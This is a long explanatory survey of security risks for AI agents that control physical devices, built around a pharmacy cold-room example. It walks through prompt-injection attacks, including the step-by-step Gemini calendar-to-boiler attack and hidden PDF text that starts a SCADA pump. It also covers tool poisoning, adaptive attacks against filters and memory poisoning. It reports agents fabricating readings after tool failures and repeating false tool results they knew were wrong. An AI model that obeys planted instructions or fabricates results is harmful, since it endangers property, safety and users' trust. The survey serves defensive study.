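Robots allow a stronger check because they can measure the position of their own joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* proposes comparing those measurements with the camera image. One of its test attacks, which adds a second robot arm to the picture, cut the π0 model's success rate to between 25% and 61%. The joint measurements are evidence about the real arm that doesn't come from the camera, but they help less with objects the robot isn't touching.

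Audio and video recordings often pick up traces of the slight, moment-to-moment changes in the frequency of mains electricity. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that these traces can help confirm when and where someone made a recording. The check needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is far too slow for a power-grid relay that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds but could be fast enough for a cold room. The check could expose an old recording fed directly into the system, but not a television playing in the room, because the microphone really is recording there at that moment.

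Developers can also train the model on corrupted images. Lu, Chen and colleagues did this with their six camera attacks. OpenVLA's success rate in one group of simulated tasks rose from zero to 67% under medium-strength ultrasound blur, but fell by about three percentage points when there was no attack. When radio interference cut the image, the success rate in the same group rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. The tests used the same six types of attack as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the model would handle a new one.

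Protecting one sense does not protect the others. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 kinds of disturbance in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* and found that models hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to other kinds. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that making a model robust to changes in lighting can leave it unable to tell colours apart.

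### When should an agent obey a sign?

A better camera makes a forged sign easier to read. Removing all text from the image stopped every attack in Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, but the researchers warn that it may also prevent a robot from doing tasks that require reading labels. Their other defences left the text in place. A written warning to the model stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and a two-stage check stopped 85% to 100%.

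A robot should obey some signs over its user's instructions. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives the example of a "Do Not Enter" sign when the user has told the robot to go ahead. But the robot's vision system processes both genuine and forged signs as pixels, with no record of who put up the sign.

Burbano and colleagues think that authentication can work in a closed setting, such as a home where a smart speaker obeys only the residents. Authentication fails on a public street, where a self-driving car may have to obey a road worker it has never seen. They argue that an agent must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task.

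Suppose a pharmacist adds a camera so that an agent can read the labels on deliveries. The agent could use a label to choose a shelf for the box, but never to decide whether to open the door. A forged label could still send medicine to the wrong shelf, and a genuine emergency notice beside the door would have no effect on the lock.

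## What can go wrong at the device APIs?

An agent's command passes through several programs before a device acts on it. Each program checks something about the command, but a harmful command can still pass all the checks.

### The path of a command

Suppose the agent in the pharmacy's cold room changes the temperature through MCP. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the first part of the path. The host, the AI application that runs the model, connects to each tool server through a program called a client. The client fetches the server's list of tools, passes on the model's calls and returns the results. The server sends the command to the device platform, which forwards it to the controller, often through the manufacturer's cloud. The controller switches the compressor on or off.

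The pharmacist wants 5 °C, but the agent sends a setpoint (a target temperature) of 12 °C. The controller accepts anything from −5 to 20 °C because its manufacturer also sells it for wine cellars. The table shows what happens to the command.

| Where the command is | What that part checks | What happens to 12 °C |
|---|---|---|
| AI application | May ask a person to approve the call | Passes if the owner has chosen to allow the tool every time |
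| MCP server | The login, the tool's name and the form of the arguments | Passes: the agent has logged in, and 12 is a number |
| Device platform | Whether this account may control this device | Passes: controlling the temperature is the agent's job |
| Manufacturer's cloud or MQTT broker | The login token and, if properly set up, permission for this device | Passes |
| Controller | The message format and the range | Passes: 12 lies between −5 and 20 |
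| Compressor | Nothing | Stays off until the room has warmed to 12 °C |

Some installations combine or skip parts of this path. Home Assistant, for example, acts as both the MCP server and the device platform.

To keep the cold room between 2 and 8 °C, the system has to reject some setpoints inside that range, because the temperature swings around the setpoint. If it swings by 1 °C either way, a setpoint of 7.5 °C lets the room reach 8.5 °C, and the stock spoils above 8 °C. The permitted range therefore has to be 3 to 7 °C. Even a setpoint of 5 °C can spoil the stock if an attacker has made the sensors read too low.

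*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes putting such limits in a bridge, a program between the AI application and the device. For each command, a file lists the permitted range, the physical unit and the permission that the caller needs. The bridge blocks any call that breaks these rules before it reaches the device. It can also request a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without carrying it out. The device normally accepts any message that reaches it, so an attacker who gets onto its network can bypass the bridge unless the owner has switched on message authentication.

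Units are a particular problem. In Yang's example, a user asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, and the model sends 72 to a device that uses Celsius. The reverse mistake could freeze the pharmacy's stock. If the model sends a setpoint of 5, meaning Celsius, to a controller that works in Fahrenheit, the setpoint becomes −15 °C, which a controller also sold for freezers would accept. Stating the unit in the tool's description helps the model choose the right number, but the bridge can't check whether the model has converted the temperature correctly.

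### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a failure that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two parties and had no way to distinguish which one it was using.

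The cold-room agent is in much the same position when it acts on a supplier's notice. The checks in the table establish that the agent is allowed to change the temperature, but not who led it to do so. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this misuse of an agent's privileges among the main goals of attackers. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that the attack can work even if the tool's code is safe and its interface is well designed.

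For ordinary programs, one remedy is to make each request carry the requester's permission. The compiler would then have opened the output file with the user's permission, and the attempt to overwrite the billing records would have failed. The same remedy works if the supplier's agent sends a formal request to unlock the pharmacy's door. It is much harder to apply when the supplier's influence comes from a sentence in a service report, because the tool call that follows doesn't record which sentence caused it.

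### Permissions that are too broad

The damage a confused deputy can do depends on its permissions. Home Assistant, a widely used platform, can give an AI application two built-in sets of tools, according to its documentation from November 2026. The first, called Device control, reads and operates only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The second, also called Home Assistant, can read the state of every device along with the logs and history, and can perform any action on the platform. Only administrators can use this second set.

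A new installation offers all the tool sets at its main web address, including any that add-ons bring later, and requires an administrator's login. This keeps ordinary users away from the most powerful tools, but an owner who accepts the defaults gives the AI application an administrator's powers. The application logs in through the OAuth standard, which gives it a token instead of the owner's password. A tricked agent can still misuse that token.

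The owner can reduce these powers. A read-only option removes the tools that change anything, but it is off by default and doesn't apply to the separate addresses that each tool set has alongside the main one. For the cold room, the safest documented setup that still lets the agent work is probably to use the Device control address with an ordinary account and expose only the temperature control and sensors. The agent then couldn't open the door. But if the pharmacist later exposes the lock to a voice assistant, the agent gains access to it too, because both use the same list of exposed devices.

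None of these options limits the value an agent may send. A rule that keeps the setpoint between 3 and 7 °C has to be implemented elsewhere, such as in the controller.

Security researchers often distinguish tools that only read data from tools that change something, as *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) does. An agent that can only read puts the medicine at much less risk, but it may still leak information. A burglar could use a door sensor's history, for instance, to work out when the pharmacy is usually empty.

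Yang measured the effect of permissions on a smart lamp with three tools for setting its brightness, changing its label and rebooting it. Five language models made 675 tool calls in response to adversarial prompts, including 138 attempts to reboot the lamp. The bridge rejected all 138 because the caller had no permission to reboot it. A check against plain MCP tool descriptions allowed them all. That comparison is somewhat unfair to MCP, since a server can check the account's permissions separately, as Home Assistant does. The bridge would also have accepted the calls if the owner had granted permission to reboot.

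The lamp test also included prompts containing an attacker's instruction. In 153 of the 160 resulting calls, the model tried to copy the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and in the other seven it tried to reboot the lamp. The bridge stopped all seven reboots and 118 of the labels, or 78% of the calls overall. Yang had added limits on the length and characters of labels after the bridge stopped only 30% in an earlier run, so the higher figure partly reflects tuning to this kind of attack. The other 35 labels would have reached the lamp, where an agent could read them later.

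### Misleading tool descriptions

An MCP server supplies a written description of each tool. The model reads the descriptions from all the connected servers to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. If the pharmacy adds a delivery-tracking server that an attacker runs, the attacker can falsely state in a tool description that the cold room must be warmer before a delivery arrives. The agent may then raise the setpoint with the compressor's genuine tool, and the compressor's server receives a valid call.

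Researchers call this tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025) tested it on 20 agents, using real MCP servers. The attack success rate was above 60% for several models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. *MCPTox* also took attack texts from tests of indirect prompt injection and put them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. This result may stay relevant for longer. Tool poisoning needs its own wording, so a developer can't assume that an agent that resists instructions in an email will also resist them in a tool description.

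Approving a server once is not enough, because its tool descriptions can change afterwards. *LLM agents security duality* cites an attack that put malicious tool documents into MCP servers that had already passed review, and made the agent choose the attacker's tool. An attacker can also give a hostile server nearly the same name as a legitimate one. The host could save each approved description and stop using a tool if its description changes, but this wouldn't help if the description was misleading from the start.

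### False tool results

The agent also relies on what tools send back. Someone who controls the compressor's server could report that the compressor is running when it is off. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses the term "trust gap" for the difference between how safe agents assume such results are and how exposed those results are to attackers. It also describes attacks in which altered results keep sending the agent to look somewhere else, trapping it in a loop even if it believes nothing false. Meanwhile, the stock in the cold room could warm up.

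Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often 14 models repeated errors from a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the tools' results before the agents saw them. When the errors were plausible, the agents included them in their final answers in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code.

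False search results led the models to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted false answers about half the time. Some agents wrote the correct value in their reasoning, then gave the user the false one without a warning.

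None of these tools controlled a device, and the rates may differ for one that does. An agent can check a claim about Laika against what the model learned in training, but not a claim about the cold room's current temperature. In the search tests, agents adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, which suggests that device readings could be especially hard to question. Telling the agents to verify results reduced errors for all three tools. In the cold room, that instruction helps only if the agent has other evidence to check, such as the compressor's electricity use.

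The evidence on attacks through tools is comparatively good, but it comes mostly from software. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. These studies concentrated on prompts and reasoning, memory and tools, mainly with single agents. The paper lists risks to physical systems among its open questions.

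An agent can do worse with a tool that returns false results than with no tool at all. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that when misleading feedback persisted, agents that normally benefited from tools could do worse than matched agents that received no feedback. Similarly, an agent that keeps receiving false readings that the room is too cold could do more damage than one that leaves the setpoint alone.

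An attacker may not need to forge a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding it in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened almost entirely when nothing in the tool's reply marked it as a failure. If an attacker blocks the thermometer's messages and the tool server returns an empty reply marked as successful, the agent might report 5 °C without any reading. In the study, adding one sentence about failures to the prompt cut the fabrication rate roughly tenfold. The tool server should also report the missing reading as an error, so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

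### Weak separation between customers: the DJI Romo

Many manufacturers run one cloud service for all their customers. The service has to check each customer's login and which devices that customer may use. If it checks only the login, one customer may be able to use another's devices. This happened in February 2026 with a robot vacuum made by DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, he used an AI coding assistant to help work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, so he could reach live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps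 of people's homes.

The vacuums exchanged messages with DJI through an MQTT broker. A broker should check a program's token when it connects, then check whether the program may read each topic it requests. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's broker had no access rules for individual topics. Any customer with a valid token could therefore subscribe to a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics. Azdoufal's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

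DJI said it had always encrypted the connections. The encryption didn't protect the messages here because it ended at the broker, which then sent them in readable form to Azdoufal, even though he wasn't entitled to them.

It is less clear how much Azdoufal could still control when he went public. *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of The Verge's report, describes a demonstration on 10 February in which he obtained the floor plan of a journalist's home. He could not drive the robot there or use its camera, because DJI had already restricted this access. He said he had tested remote control earlier with a friend.

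DJI repaired the fault on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install. The first patch, on 8 February, missed some servers, and a second on 10 February covered the rest. A separate flaw let Azdoufal view his own camera without its security PIN. DroneXL reported in March that DJI had fixed this by late February and had paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the main problem itself in late January and has no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

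The coding assistant helped Azdoufal write a program, and the program exposed an ordinary authorisation flaw. No AI agent ran the vacuums or was tricked. Zhan and colleagues attribute the breach to compromised credentials, but Azdoufal used his own valid token. *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier, 2026) treats the incident as another example of poor IoT security. AI made the discovery easier, and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) warns that coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit such flaws.

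DJI says the Romo is certified to ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for consumer devices, but device testing can overlook a missing permission rule on the manufacturer's servers. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* now advertises end-to-end encryption. That usually means the servers pass on data they can't read, so the same mistake would expose much less.

If the manufacturer of the pharmacy's controller had left out the same rule, another customer could read the cold room's temperatures. If the manufacturer's broker also failed to check who may publish to each topic, that customer could send false readings to the agent or commands directly to the compressor. The pharmacist couldn't fix this by restricting the agent, because the fault would be on the manufacturer's servers.

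## How does text from outside become a command?

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker sends it through the channel the agent takes instructions from. Usually the attacker types it into the chat, but *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also counts a tampered task queue or API call. An indirect injection is planted elsewhere, such as in an email, and an innocent user sets it off, possibly long after the attacker planted it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch, because the text influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it.

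Refusing is not enough to stop an indirect injection. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that when a user tries to talk a model into something harmful, the model only has to turn the request down. The pharmacist's request that the cold-room agent read a service report is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the report. If it rejected every report that contained a suspicious sentence, an attacker could plant one to keep it from reading about a real fault.

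### Where outside text enters

Signs and overheard speech can put words into the prompt, but most outside text reaches an IoT-connected agent through ordinary software.

- Messages: anyone who knows the pharmacy's email address can write to it.
- Calendars: depending on the owner's settings, a stranger's invitation can appear in the calendar before the owner has accepted it.
- Manuals: the agent may look up the compressor's limits in a specification sheet. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) warns that companies now use language models to turn existing industrial documents into new ones, so one planted instruction can falsify the documents that follow.
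- Device names: *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) prints a typical smart-home prompt, which lists every device with its state and permitted range before the user's request. Whoever can name a device can therefore add words to every prompt of this kind.
- Error strings: a log often records the username from a failed login. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) includes attempted usernames among the log fields that an attacker can choose. Someone without a password could enter a sentence as the username on the compressor's controller. The controller would reject the login and save the sentence for the agent to read.
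- Free-text telemetry: alongside its numbers, a device may send a technician's comment or a description of a fault.

### Why type checks let the text through

Databases and device platforms usually check that each value has the right type. The table shows how such checks might handle a record from the cold room.

| Field | Rule | Would a sentence pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A number from −40 to 60 | No |
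| Compressor state | "On", "off" or "fault" | No |
| Device name | Text of up to 100 characters | Yes |
| Fault description | Text of any length | Yes |

A hundred characters hold about 15 English words, which is enough for an order to unlock a door. An input check would accept the order because it is valid text. A parameterised query would stop the database from running it as SQL, but the database would still store it and return it word for word. An MQTT broker forwards the content of a message without interpreting it, and a program that checks only the message's structure would find nothing wrong. The text starts to work as a command only when the model reads it.

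Manufacturers could close some of these openings by making devices send codes instead of text. If the compressor reports "fault 12" and the agent's software looks up the meaning in a fixed list, an attacker can report the wrong fault but can't send the agent text of their own. Emails and service reports can't be replaced with codes in this way.

### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, including an attack on a home. Some of these assistants could operate lights, heating and windows through Google Home.

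1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attacker needs the victim's email address but no password.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The main model, called the orchestrator, starts a calendar agent to fetch them.
3. The calendar agent returns the titles, and the attacker's instructions enter the orchestrator's context with them.
4. The instructions tell Gemini to wait until the user types an everyday reply, such as "thanks".
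5. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler or the lights, or opens a window.

The delay got around a safeguard in which Google let only the orchestrator start other agents and kept each agent's working context private. The calendar agent therefore could not call Google Home, but its output went to the orchestrator, which could. The victim's polite reply then gave the orchestrator another turn to act. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because people check their calendars so often that the attacker hardly has to wait.

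The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes and give each a risk rating.

| Class | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the injection affects the current session | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: the instructions survive the session | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: the agent that read the text also does the harm | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
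| Automatic agent invocation: the text sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), filming the user over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

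The evidence is stronger for some of the 14 attacks than for others. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on someone else's earlier demonstration. They say an attacker could build the worm from the email theft. They ran the experiments on their own accounts and recorded them on video, but they don't report how often each attack failed.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. They rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm of each attack and took the worst of the four as its impact. Opening a window counts as critical because of the privacy harm, since someone could photograph the resident through it. Its safety rating, based on the chance of a burglary, is one step lower.

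For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks need only a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3), prepare in less than a day (3) and rely on something the user does often (2). The average is

(3 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating. The paper states that 73% of the threats came out as high to critical. Its own list has ten out of 14, which is 71%.

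The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google then required the user's confirmation for more of the sensitive actions, including device control. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them. Google also says that its staff reran the original prompts with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked, but it gives no figures.

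Nassi and colleagues then reassessed the risk, assuming protections of their own. These included isolating agents from each other, requiring confirmation after the assistant reads outside data, and comparing what the assistant does with and without that data. They estimated that an attacker would need an AI expert, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. The likelihood score fell to 1.17, and every risk fell to medium or below.

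They didn't test this by attacking a protected assistant. A small scoring change would also alter the result, because the highest average rated "unlikely" is 1.2. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and six of the 14 risks, including the opened window, would be rated high again.

The study tested the Gemini assistants of early 2025, which ran models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how today's assistants would respond. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) discusses the calendar attack again, but only to sort its steps into the stages of a malware attack. It notes that the planted title works when the user asks about the calendar, and that even this isn't guaranteed.

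### Pumps and server logs

Confirmation requests protect an owner only if the owner reads them. The blog post *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) describes an engineer who asks an AI model to summarise a PDF from an email. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, to change a value in the factory's SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control industrial equipment. The engineer had clicked "always accept" for such changes, so the model makes the change without asking, and a pump starts.

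In a later post, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet tried a similar attack on a simple home-made agent connected to a mock SCADA system. The agent fetched a web page containing invisible text and then switched on a simulated pump. The attack worked at least once with each of six models, from a small Qwen model running on veganmosfet's own computer to GPT-5, even though the tool's description included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment.

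The experiment was small and informal. The author shows one success per model and doesn't count the failures. The agent never asked for permission, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed specially written text. The experiment shows that the attack is possible with those models, but not how likely it is in a factory. The author advises removing every tool that can write to the SCADA system and also blocking such writes in the SCADA software.

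Researchers have tested telemetry text more thoroughly, though mostly in computer networks. *LogJack* (2026) planted 42 injections in cloud logs and tested eight models assigned to diagnose faults. It also tested commercial filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source one, but none detected the injections in the incoming logs because the log format disguised them. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, plain orders to disregard earlier instructions didn't work, but text that gave the model a new role worked better. Models that summarised logs were much easier to mislead than models that sorted them into categories.

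*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which specially written requests left misleading telemetry in a computer cluster, which led the agents maintaining the cluster to compromise it. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure stopped the attack without harming the agents' normal work.

A filter made for logs can also do far better than the general ones in *LogJack*. The filter in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) raised the share of injections caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless entries. The researchers measured this on their own collection of attacks. An attacker who studied the filter might get much more past it.

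### Filters, warnings and training

Many filters are small language models trained on examples of injections and harmless text. They split an email or a tool's reply into sentences, score each one and delete the suspicious ones before the agent sees them. Others use a larger model that also reads the user's request, so it can judge whether a sentence belongs to the task.

Delimiters and written warnings leave outside text in the prompt. Developers can also train the model by showing it many prompts in which outside text contains an order and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This makes the model less likely to obey such orders, but it may still do so.

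Instructions are hard to filter out of industrial text because manuals contain legitimate ones, such as "Switch off the compressor before opening the panel." Deleting every such sentence would remove safety warnings the agent needs, but a filter that lets them all through will also pass an attacker's command worded the same way.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers often test these defences with a fixed set of attack texts. A filter can score well by recognising the style of those texts, but a real attacker who fails can try another style. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences with attacks that are also revised after each attempt. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an injection and is told only how many times it worked, not which defence it faces. It then analyses why earlier versions succeeded or failed and writes a new one, stopping after six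 rounds.

The main test has 389 cases in simulated banking, workplace chat and travel booking. The table gives results for agents running GPT-4o-mini with the seven defences that kept the fixed attack's success rate below 13%. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
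|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL (limits actions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Ma and colleagues open their paper by comparing five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attack. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, was the only one against which adapting the attack brought no gain. The full results show the same for CaMeL and ROPE. Progent still let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks, slightly more than DRIFT did.

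The adapted rate is lower than the fixed rate in some rows because Ma and colleagues made the second model write new text each time. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the safer estimate.

PIGuard failed in a case where a user asks the agent to pay a bill that an attacker has edited. In the fixed attack, the bill contains a message addressed to the AI assistant, which PIGuard deletes. In the adapted attack, the bill contains false information instead, listing a fee and the attacker's account as the payee. No sentence looks like an order, so PIGuard passes the whole bill and the agent pays it. In the cold room, a forged specification sheet that gives the wrong storage temperature could get past a filter in the same way.

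### Tasks that leave the decision to the text

An agent is also more exposed when the user lets an outside document determine its actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. With the PIGuard filter in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% of cases in which the user had specified the whole task. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but the gap appeared with other filters too.

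IoT owners often want an agent to follow instructions it receives from others. If the owner tells it to "do whatever the supplier's notices require", whoever writes a notice can choose the action. A specific command such as "Set the cold room to 5 °C" gives an attacker little to exploit.

Some defences resist injected commands by ignoring outside information, which makes them look better in tests that don't require it. A cold-room agent that ignored its telemetry would be hard to trick, but it could not control the temperature. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent had to base its decisions on information it found while working. None was secure, useful and fast at once, and some of those that restrict actions cost up to three times as much to run.

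Progent had a similar problem in a second set of tests by Ma and colleagues, which used more open-ended tasks. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence, 6.7% with Progent and 43.3% with ROPE. ROPE let through 2.9% of adapted attacks, giving it the best balance in those tests between completing tasks and blocking attacks.

### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models did much better in the main test. With no added defence, adapted attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini in 8.7% of cases and against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.8%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a larger model, resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks by itself. Adding the PIGuard filter stopped the rest, but adapted attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, and the filter cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. If a model already resists attacks well, such a filter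 may do the owner more harm than good.

Ma and colleagues didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none of their simulated agents controlled a device. The team ran each test once, so small differences may be due to chance, and searched only briefly for better injections. They cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge of each defence, large resources and help from human experts beat most filters and prompt-based defences more than 90% of the time.

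Even for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.8%, seven of 389 attempts worked. Email is nearly free to send, and if each forged notice had an independent 1.8% chance of success, an attacker who sent one a day would have a better than even chance of getting a command through within 39 days. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that ignores one notice may ignore all similar ones, but the owner of a door lock can't rely on that.

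## How does an attack persist in an agent's memory?

An attacker who fools the cold-room agent once with a forged notice may not need to send another. If the agent saves the false claim to memory, the claim can return to the prompt weeks later, even after someone has deleted the email. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Dash, Ge and colleagues explain in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the prompt every time it works.

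### What an agent remembers

| Kind of memory | Example from the cold room | How it gets there | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Recent readings and an email the agent has just opened | The software adds it during the task | Until the session ends or the space runs out |
| Saved user facts | The pharmacist wants 5 °C | The user asks for it, or the model decides it is worth keeping | In some agents, at the start of every session |
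| Retrieved records | What the agent did about last month's compressor alarm | The software saves it after a task | When a new task resembles the old one |
| Summaries | A paragraph that replaces a week of messages | The model writes it when the context fills up or a session ends | In place of the original messages |
| Stored skills | The steps for restarting the compressor after a power cut | The model turns a finished task into a procedure | When a task matches the procedure |

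Attackers can also exploit the agent's current context. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes how they fill it with harmless conversation until the agent's safety rules drop out. The software can prevent this by pinning the rules so they stay in the prompt.

Dash and colleagues consider skills an especially valuable target because the agent follows them step by step. One agent they tested, HERMES, also revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. In the cold room, a skill for clearing alarms might include an attacker's step that unlocks the door. The lock opens without an error each time, so the agent keeps the step.

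### How the software chooses records

A long-term memory can be far too large for the prompt, so the software retrieves only the records that most resemble the current task. An embedding model first turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the agent's question. The software then compares the question's vector q with each record's vector r by cosine similarity:

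cos(q, r) = (q · r) ÷ (|q| × |r|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about an alarm is (3, 4) and a record about the same alarm is (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A delivery record at (4, −3) scores 0. The software ranks the records by score and copies the top few into the prompt.

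Suppose the cold-room agent has 1,000 records and retrieves three at a time. Five genuine records are about the compressor's high-pressure alarm. An attacker has added a false one, in which a technician cleared the alarm by leaving the compressor off overnight. When the alarm sounds, the false record scores 0.94 and the best genuine ones score 0.91 and 0.89.

The false record makes up 0.1% of the memory but a third of what the model reads about the alarm. Similarity search retrieves it every time the agent asks the same question, until more similar records replace it in the results. If the software picked three records at random, the false one would appear in 0.3% of prompts. If the agent follows the false record, a room that starts at 5 °C and warms as in the earlier sensor example passes 8 °C after about 67 minutes.

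Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, not whether either is true. An attacker can therefore raise a false record's score by wording it like the question the agent will probably ask. A rare alarm is a better target than a common one because fewer genuine records compete with the false one.

### How a summary loses the source

An agent might read an email from an unknown address that claims the high-pressure alarm is harmless on this compressor. At the end of the week, the model summarizes its messages and writes "The high-pressure alarm is harmless on this compressor." The summary omits the sender, so when the agent reads it later, the claim looks like something the agent had established itself.

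Dash and colleagues trace this persistence to summary prompts that don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. Repeating a false claim makes it more likely to persist, since the model tends to treat repeated claims as important. Attackers can also make their text long enough to fill the context, which triggers a summary while the false claim is still there. In the researchers' tests, attacks based on repetition got the attacker's content into memory in 45.1% of cases on an agent called OpenClaw and 85.2% on HERMES.

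A summary can also drop a condition. If the pharmacist allows the door to open for technicians only while she is present, the summary may keep the permission but omit that she must be present.

*MemPoison* (2026), however, tested ten agents and found that summarising notes partly weakened the attack, while memories that kept records intact were the most vulnerable. It also found that tool results and messages from other agents corrupted memory more often than the user's own input did. This is a particular risk for an IoT-connected agent, which gets most of its information from tools.

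### Early attacks on agent memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a powerful attacker who can add records to the agent's memory, knows the embedding model and can get a short trigger phrase into the user's request. The attacker optimises the phrase by computer so that any request containing it lands close to the poisoned records in the embedding space and far from everything else.

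The researchers poisoned 20 of about 23,000 records for a driving agent, 4 of 10,000 for a question-answering agent and 2 of 700 for a medical agent. The medical agent's share was 0.29%, although the paper's abstract gives the share as below 0.1%. The attack achieved its final goal in about 63% of cases. The average success rate above 80% reported in the abstract is how often all the retrieved records were poisoned.

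Getting the trigger into a request is hard when a person types the request. It may be easier in a building, where an attacker who controls one device could make it report a fault description containing the trigger, which the agent then uses in its search.

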